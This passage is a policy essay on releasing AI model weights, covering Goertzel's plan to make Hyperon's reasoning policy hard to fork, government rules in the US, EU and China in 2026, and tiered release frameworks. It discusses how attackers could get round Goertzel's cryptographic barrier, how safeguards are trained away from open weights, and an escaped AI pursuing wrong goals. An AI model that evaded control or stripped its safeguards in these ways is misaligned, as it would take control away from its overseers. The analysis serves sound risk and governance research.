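Sharing weights only with researchers works as long as every recipient keeps them secure. If thirty institutions each independently have a 2% chance of leaking a model within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 45%. Meta's first LLaMA models leaked in about a week. The developer could instead let researchers run their experiments on its own machines, much as one commenter proposed for AGI code in 2010. The researchers would then have no copies to leak, but the developer could refuse experiments that might embarrass it.

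If a developer offers a model as a service before releasing the weights, it can see how people misuse the model while it can still cut off their access. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Twelve days is long enough to notice some problems, but cancelling the release because of them is harder once a company has announced a date.

*Beyond the Binary* (2025), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes combining such restrictions in tiers. Developers would publish a model's weights only if they had credible evidence that they could control the risks, and more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions. In the highest tiers, verified users might get the weights for approved purposes, much as some researchers get access to restricted medical databases. Most weaker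 models would stay fully open. But the evidence would have to come largely from safeguards like the ones above, which do not yet work reliably against people who have the weights.

### Goertzel's plan for a network that is hard to fork

In 2026 Goertzel proposed a different solution for open AGI projects, in which people could copy the code but not the intelligence. He is still generally happy for others to fork his work. But in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* he lists "forkability" as one of seven conditions that determine whether open or closed development is safer. He also accepts that anyone can download ordinary open weights and train away their safeguards.

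Goertzel wants to run Hyperon across many computers with no central owner, using a blockchain (a shared record that the computers maintain together) called ASI:Chain. The network would constantly update its shared knowledge, and its members would build up reputations. Someone who copied the code would get neither the knowledge nor the reputations, and the copy would fall further behind as more people joined the network. Goertzel calls this advantage a soft moat and admits that a determined state might rebuild enough of the network to overcome it. A weaker copy could still be dangerous. He imagines terrorists using an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network to design a biological weapon.

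*Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* adds a technical barrier, which Goertzel calls cryptographic laterality. Hyperon works partly by logical reasoning, and at every point it has a vast number of possible next steps. Goertzel thinks the hardest problem is choosing among them, and that the system can only learn to do it from long experience in many subjects. Whoever copied this learned skill would have the most valuable part of the system, so he wants to make sure that no complete copy exists anywhere. The plan works as follows:

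1. The network learns which reasoning steps tend to succeed in different subjects, and combines these lessons into a general policy for choosing steps.
2. It splits the policy into encoded shares and distributes them among many computers. A small number of shares reveals nothing about the policy.
3. When a program on the network needs to choose a difficult step, a large enough group of computers works out the answer jointly, without putting the policy back together.
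4. The program receives only a narrow instruction, such as to look up a certain fact, combine two conclusions or refuse the task.

Computers can calculate with a secret number that none of them holds. Suppose three computers share the secret digit 7. Two of them hold random digits, say 4 and 8, and the third holds 5, which makes the total end in 7. Any two of these digits reveal nothing about the secret, because the third could be anything. The computers share a second secret, 6, in the same way, as 3, 9 and 4. Each computer then adds its own two digits and announces the last digit of the result. The announced digits are 7, 7 and 9, which add up to 23. This ends in 3, as does 7 + 6, so the computers have found the last digit of the sum without revealing either secret.

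More complicated calculations work on the same principle but are much slower, so most of Hyperon's reasoning would run in the normal way. The size of the group would depend on the danger. An everyday question might need no group, while one that combined biology, chemistry and security might need trusted computers from each field, independent checkers and the approval of the network's governing body.

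By Goertzel's criterion, the network is safe from forking if the best separate copy that an attacker could build with a given budget and amount of time is too weak to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the whole network is far above the level of ability at which a copy could cause one. Nobody knows what that level is, and Goertzel's own example of the terrorists suggests that it could be low.

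Goertzel names several ways around the barrier. An attacker could take over enough computers, or control a group by creating many false identities. A single carelessly handled log file could expose the policy. Someone could also watch the network's choices for a long time and train a model to imitate them. Goertzel considers this form of distillation the main remaining threat. He would limit and monitor requests, and he hopes the policy will change too quickly for anyone to imitate it well. So far he has written a first draft of the mathematics for the plan, and his colleagues are still building the network it would run on.

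### Whether such a network would still be open source

Under this plan, Hyperon's code could keep its open-source licence, and anyone could use it to start another network. But the new network would have to learn its own policy for choosing steps, which would hold it back only for as long as the learning took. The plan is like publishing a model's code and withholding its weights, except that no company would hold the withheld part. A project can publish its code and still make its mind hard to fork, but it cannot give everyone the full freedoms of open source over that mind, because those include the freedom to fork it.

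The plan would keep some important benefits of openness. Many people could contribute, and no single owner could quietly change the system's goals. Outsiders could check the code, but would have more trouble checking what the system had learned. Part 1 of Goertzel's essay recommends Hyperon partly because people can read its chains of reasoning, unlike the workings of a neural network. Under the plan in Part 2, people could still read many of the steps, but the policy that selected the most important ones would be secret from everybody, including safety researchers.

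### Protection against accidents

Filtering and removable modules take away knowledge, but an AI that escapes human control may not need any particular dangerous fact. Its tendency to pursue the wrong goals could be enough. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much less well on tendencies than on knowledge. When other teams filtered toxic and harmful text from training data, some of their models became easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Those teams suggested that a model may need examples of bad behaviour in its training data to avoid it.

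Removing knowledge could still limit the damage. An escaped AI that knew little virology would find it harder to make a virus, at least until it looked up the information. But the abilities that people worry about in a proto-AGI are general ones, such as planning, learning and improving its own code. If a developer removed those, the system it shared would hardly be a proto-AGI.

Published models also allow smaller accidents. Tse and colleagues warn that training a model further on common, harmless data can weaken its safety training, and *Beyond the Binary* adds that standard tests often miss this. Filtering helps a little here, because harmless training does not restore the knowledge that filtering removed.

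Restricting who gets a system protects against both misuse and accidents, since people without a copy cannot launch it for any reason. Goertzel's network might also protect against both, by requiring several parties to agree before it takes a dangerous step. In the earlier example, five well-meaning holders each had a 16% chance of wrongly thinking a harmful launch was safe, which made the chance that at least one would launch 58%. If at least three of the five had to agree, and their errors were independent, the chance of a launch would fall to 3%.

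A group can still make a mistake together, especially if its members rely on the same evidence. Goertzel writes that "Non-forkability is not non-abusability", because an authorised group can also ask for something harmful. He concedes that a young network would not have full protection, which builds up only as the network gathers protected experience. If Hyperon became a proto-AGI during that early period, a single holder might be able to copy it and launch it alone.

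## What could bind everyone who holds the system

Developers choose their own safeguards and release plans, so a careless developer can ignore what the careful ones do. A government could hold every developer within its reach to the same rule. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt argued that governments were very unlikely to do this for AGI, and enough has happened since to check their reasoning.

### The 2012 argument against bans

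Goertzel and Pitt expected some countries to ban AGI development after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI was a real prospect in the short to medium term. Other countries would press on for the benefits. The technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate, and a country could hide AGI work from its rivals more easily than a nuclear test. A failed ban might be worse than none, because it would shift development from cooperative countries to rogue ones. If progress stalled after the Sputnik moment, however, they thought countries might have time to agree on treaties like those for nuclear weapons.

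Goertzel and Pitt thought an earlier ban was just as unlikely. Early AGI technology would bring large economic gains, and if one country slowed down, others would speed up. Officials would also struggle to say where ordinary AI ended and proto-AGI began. They asked whether anyone would really stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing a government-approved formula with better machine-learning code. They could find no good example of an advanced economy slowing a vaguely defined, profitable and widely used technology because of speculative long-term risks. Governments had slowed nuclear power, but it was easy to define, its risks were immediate and its economic benefits were relatively modest.

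Claude Mythos Preview had some of the effect of a Sputnik moment on the American government, though people disagree about whether such a moment has happened. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, the White House sped up its work on AI safety after Anthropic warned in April 2026 how good the model was at finding software flaws.

The White House's next move fits the prediction about competition well. President Trump pulled an early version of an executive order on AI security amid concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* quotes his worry that with too many restrictions "all of a sudden we come in second to China".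 The early draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other partners. The signed order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Officials have had less trouble defining what to regulate than Goertzel and Pitt expected, because they use things they can measure and don't need a definition of AGI. The American order relies on secret tests of hacking ability. A Chinese proposal relies on a model's size, the computing power used to train it and its place in rankings. But a system can be dangerous without crossing such a threshold. Hyperon, for example, might become a proto-AGI while using far less computing power than a large language model.

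Goertzel and Pitt were partly right about monitoring. Training a leading model now takes machines that cost billions of dollars, and those are harder to hide than a team of programmers. But the finished weights fit on a few hard drives, so they are easy to hide.

Governments have also shown that they can stop a particular model quickly. In the summer of 2026 the White House raised a security vulnerability with Anthropic, which disputed its severity. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the government then imposed export controls, which forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. The controls worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights.

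### Whom each rule would reach

A rule can apply to developers before they publish, to people who pass copies on, or to people who run them:

| Instrument | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Holders who obey them or can be sued | Criminals, hostile states and anyone the developer cannot trace |
| Rules for hosting platforms | People looking for a copy in the usual places | People who already have one |
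| Ban on business use | Law-abiding companies in one country | Everyone else |
| Testing before release | Developers in the countries that require it | Foreign developers, and everyone who holds an earlier system |
| Chip controls | Companies that need many chips to train a model | People running a finished model on hardware they can already get |
| Criminal law | Holders the police can identify and arrest | People who launch by mistake, and anyone out of reach |
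| International agreement | Developers in every country that enforces it | Countries that refuse or cheat |

Licence terms do little by themselves. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. Restrictions can also disappear when somebody modifies a model and uploads the new version. Tse and colleagues want hosting platforms to take over some of the checks that a closed developer makes, such as identifying customers and monitoring use.

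Criminal law covers more holders. The American executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The threat of prison may deter some hackers, but not someone who believes a launch is safe.

Governments could also order cloud companies not to run a particular model. This would be one of the few ways to restrict people who already have the weights, because most of them would need to rent a server to run a very large model. It would become less effective as smaller models became equally capable, and every country with suitable data centres would have to cooperate.

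### The dispute over Chinese open models

In July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, the debate turned to how businesses use them. Such a ban would affect many companies. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, describes a congressional report on American firms' use of these models. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. This figure excludes companies that run the models on their own machines. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The coding company Anysphere had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own model.

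Dario Amodei opposed the ban in the statement Anthropic published. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, so restricting what American businesses download would not stop it. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He accepts that open weights may make these risks worse, but the ban would apply to legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers, and would leave criminals and terrorists free to use the same models.

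Amodei proposed three other measures:

1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Crack down on industrial-scale distillation of American models.
3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

The first two are mainly meant to slow China's progress. They would do nothing about weights that are already public, and chip controls might even encourage Chinese companies to publish more. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that a chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve customers while training their next models. If they publish the weights, other people can supply the hardware. Chip controls are also hard to enforce. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes new American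 rules, issued on 16 November, to restrict remote use of advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been using in data centres in Southeast Asia.

Only the third measure could stop a company capable of building a dangerous open-weight model from releasing it. Amodei did not explain what should happen to a model that failed the tests. Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers could not publish the weights of a model that failed, mandatory testing could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable open models.

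Amodei also said testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Goertzel and Pitt's doubts about treaties apply here, although an agreement to test models would require less of each country than a ban on developing AGI.

In that month's open letter, which Microsoft published, technology companies argued for fewer restrictions and said prohibition was the wrong response to the risks of open weights. Open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models, and they keep customers from depending on one supplier. The companies warned that premature restrictions could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas, which resembles Goertzel and Pitt's point about failed bans. They preferred protections tied to "real and demonstrated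 harms". This standard is sensible when people can repair the damage, but the companies did not explain how it would work for irreversible harm.

Some critics thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic's business. Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign, although Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models. Critics told Axios that distillation is a standard part of AI development, and that Anthropic was poorly placed to complain about it after paying $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books.

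Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it already tests its own models and mandatory tests might keep cheaper competitors off the market. But a ban on business use would have helped its sales more directly, and Amodei opposed it. Many of the companies that signed the letter have interests too, including the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. Since both sides stand to gain, their motives are a poor guide to which is right.

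The American government has not banned Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower steps, such as bans on government purchases. In November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure might embarrass a company like Airbnb into switching, but it would not affect criminals.

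### The rules in December 2026

The American rules are voluntary. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for developing or publishing AI models.

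Officials presented the detailed framework to companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media, reports that it covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. Chinese open-weight models are exempt as well, according to The Straits Times. Xinhua adds that exempt open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jump. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check the details. In late November a White House official said the administration strongly supported open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*.

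The European Union's AI Act goes further. It applies to open-weight models as well as closed ones, and it places extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm on a large scale. Tse and colleagues list these duties as evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. Somebody who modifies a model enough to change its capabilities or risks significantly can take on a provider's duties too, though someone who secretly removes a model's safeguards at home is unlikely to report it to a regulator. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterwards.

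China proposed its own controls on 16 October, after officials had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, gives the technical thresholds for models:

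- at least 10²⁶ calculations in training;
- at least two trillion parameters, a category that includes weights;
- a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings.

Kimi K3, with about 2.78 trillion weights, exceeds the second limit. But according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), this size limit applies only to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Many large models might then be exempt.

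Most open releases could continue anyway. The commerce ministry says that technology already in the public domain is exempt and that new open-source exports will get automatic licences. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* adds that these exports can go ahead once the developer registers them. The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that an interim duty to register exports took effect immediately and lasts until the revised list comes into force. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

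Registration therefore hasn't stopped Chinese companies from releasing open weights, but the government can see from it who plans to export what. Officials could later replace automatic licences with real reviews. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop the companies from releasing weights, and he infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might.

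The American framework reviews closed models and exempts open weights, while the Chinese draft controls the transfer of weights abroad and exempts access through websites and other online services. China's approach is better for limiting how many people hold a model, since people who use one online cannot run it without the developer. But the draft gives open-source exports automatic licences, so neither government's rule makes a developer prove that a model's weights are safe to publish.

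### Who would decide on a release

Two proposals try to fill this gap. *Beyond the Binary*, a tiered-release plan that Özcan and colleagues posted to a research archive in February 2026, would have public institutions set the standards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse and colleagues published in November, leaves the decision to the developer.

| | Tiered release | Risk management framework |
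|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI safety institutes and outside experts set thresholds; developers apply them; governments enforce them | The developer, through its own risk committees and with outside audits for the most capable models |
| On what evidence | A "safety case", which links specific claims about safety to evidence | Tests of the most harmful version that someone could make from the weights, and comparison with existing systems |
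| At what threshold | Stricter conditions as capability rises, with no numbers yet | Green, yellow and red zones, set by overall judgement |
| If the risk is too high | Access for verified users only, or no release | Suspension of the release |

Özcan and colleagues want common standards because companies currently reach different decisions about similar models. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated the same month, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure that risk, so R1 was not necessarily as risky, but nobody had the authority to check before DeepSeek published it.

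Formal international standards would take too long, so the proposal starts with national institutes agreeing on tests. Experts in fields such as biology would help, and security agencies could contribute classified information. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. The plan still depends on governments to enforce it, and the institutes have different priorities.

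Tse and colleagues set their threshold by weighing three factors that increase the danger (where people might use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do after further training) against how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be safe to release in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but too dangerous in one that does not. But open weights reach both countries, so the developer would have to consider the least prepared place where someone might use them.

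They also argue that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer cannot monitor the open one or cut off its users. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights; in the yellow zone, it restricts access or releases the model in stages; and in the red zone, it suspends the release. Their list of risks leaves out loss of control, but the red lines they borrow from an earlier framework include it.

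This is more practical than the tiered plan because companies can adopt it without waiting for a law. But the unilateralist's curse still applies, because one company can call its model green and publish it even if every rival places an equivalent model in the red zone. Outside auditors can challenge that judgement but cannot overrule it. A binding rule would have to take the final decision away from the most optimistic company, and as of December 2026 no institution has that power over developers in both the United States and China.

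### Whether to wait for a first disaster

Alexander thinks campaigners should not try to restrict open weights yet. He argues that people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but demand strong action as soon as an early, limited version of it happens. He cites the September 11 attacks, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face incident. Supporters of open weights have powerful allies, so campaigners who pushed for a ban now would use up all their political influence and still fail. If criminals with open-weight models cause billions of dollars in damage, governments will act without much persuasion. If the supporters are right that defenders can cope, people will keep the freedom to own and control their AI.

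He makes an exception for takeover by a superintelligent AI, partly because the research needed to prevent it could take years.

His political argument is plausible, but recent events only partly support it. The Hugging Face attack added urgency to the White House's plans, but the result was a voluntary framework. The attack came from closed models, so it gave officials little reason to include open ones. A fatal attack with an open-weight model would probably provoke a stronger response.

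Speed is a bigger problem. The White House presented its framework 17 weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. About three weeks later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks. Suppose an open-weight model causes a limited disaster and governments need eight months to agree on a ban. The ban arrives in time if developers are twelve months away from publishing a model capable of irreversible harm. If developers are only six months away, the ban arrives two months after people can download that model.

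Özcan and colleagues reject waiting for a disaster before acting. They warn that people may discover only after a model's release that it has crossed a dangerous threshold. With a proto-AGI, there may be no limited disaster to prompt a ban, and a ban passed after the first serious launch would be useless if nobody could regain control.

Governments could agree in advance on a test result that would stop a release, instead of waiting for a disaster. This would answer part of Alexander's objection, because developers would lose nothing until a model failed the test. The agreement could work for hacking and perhaps for biology, where evaluators already have tests, if both the United States and China enforced it. It would be much harder for proto-AGI, because the test would have to detect the danger before anyone published the system, and Goertzel and Pitt did not know how to build such a test.
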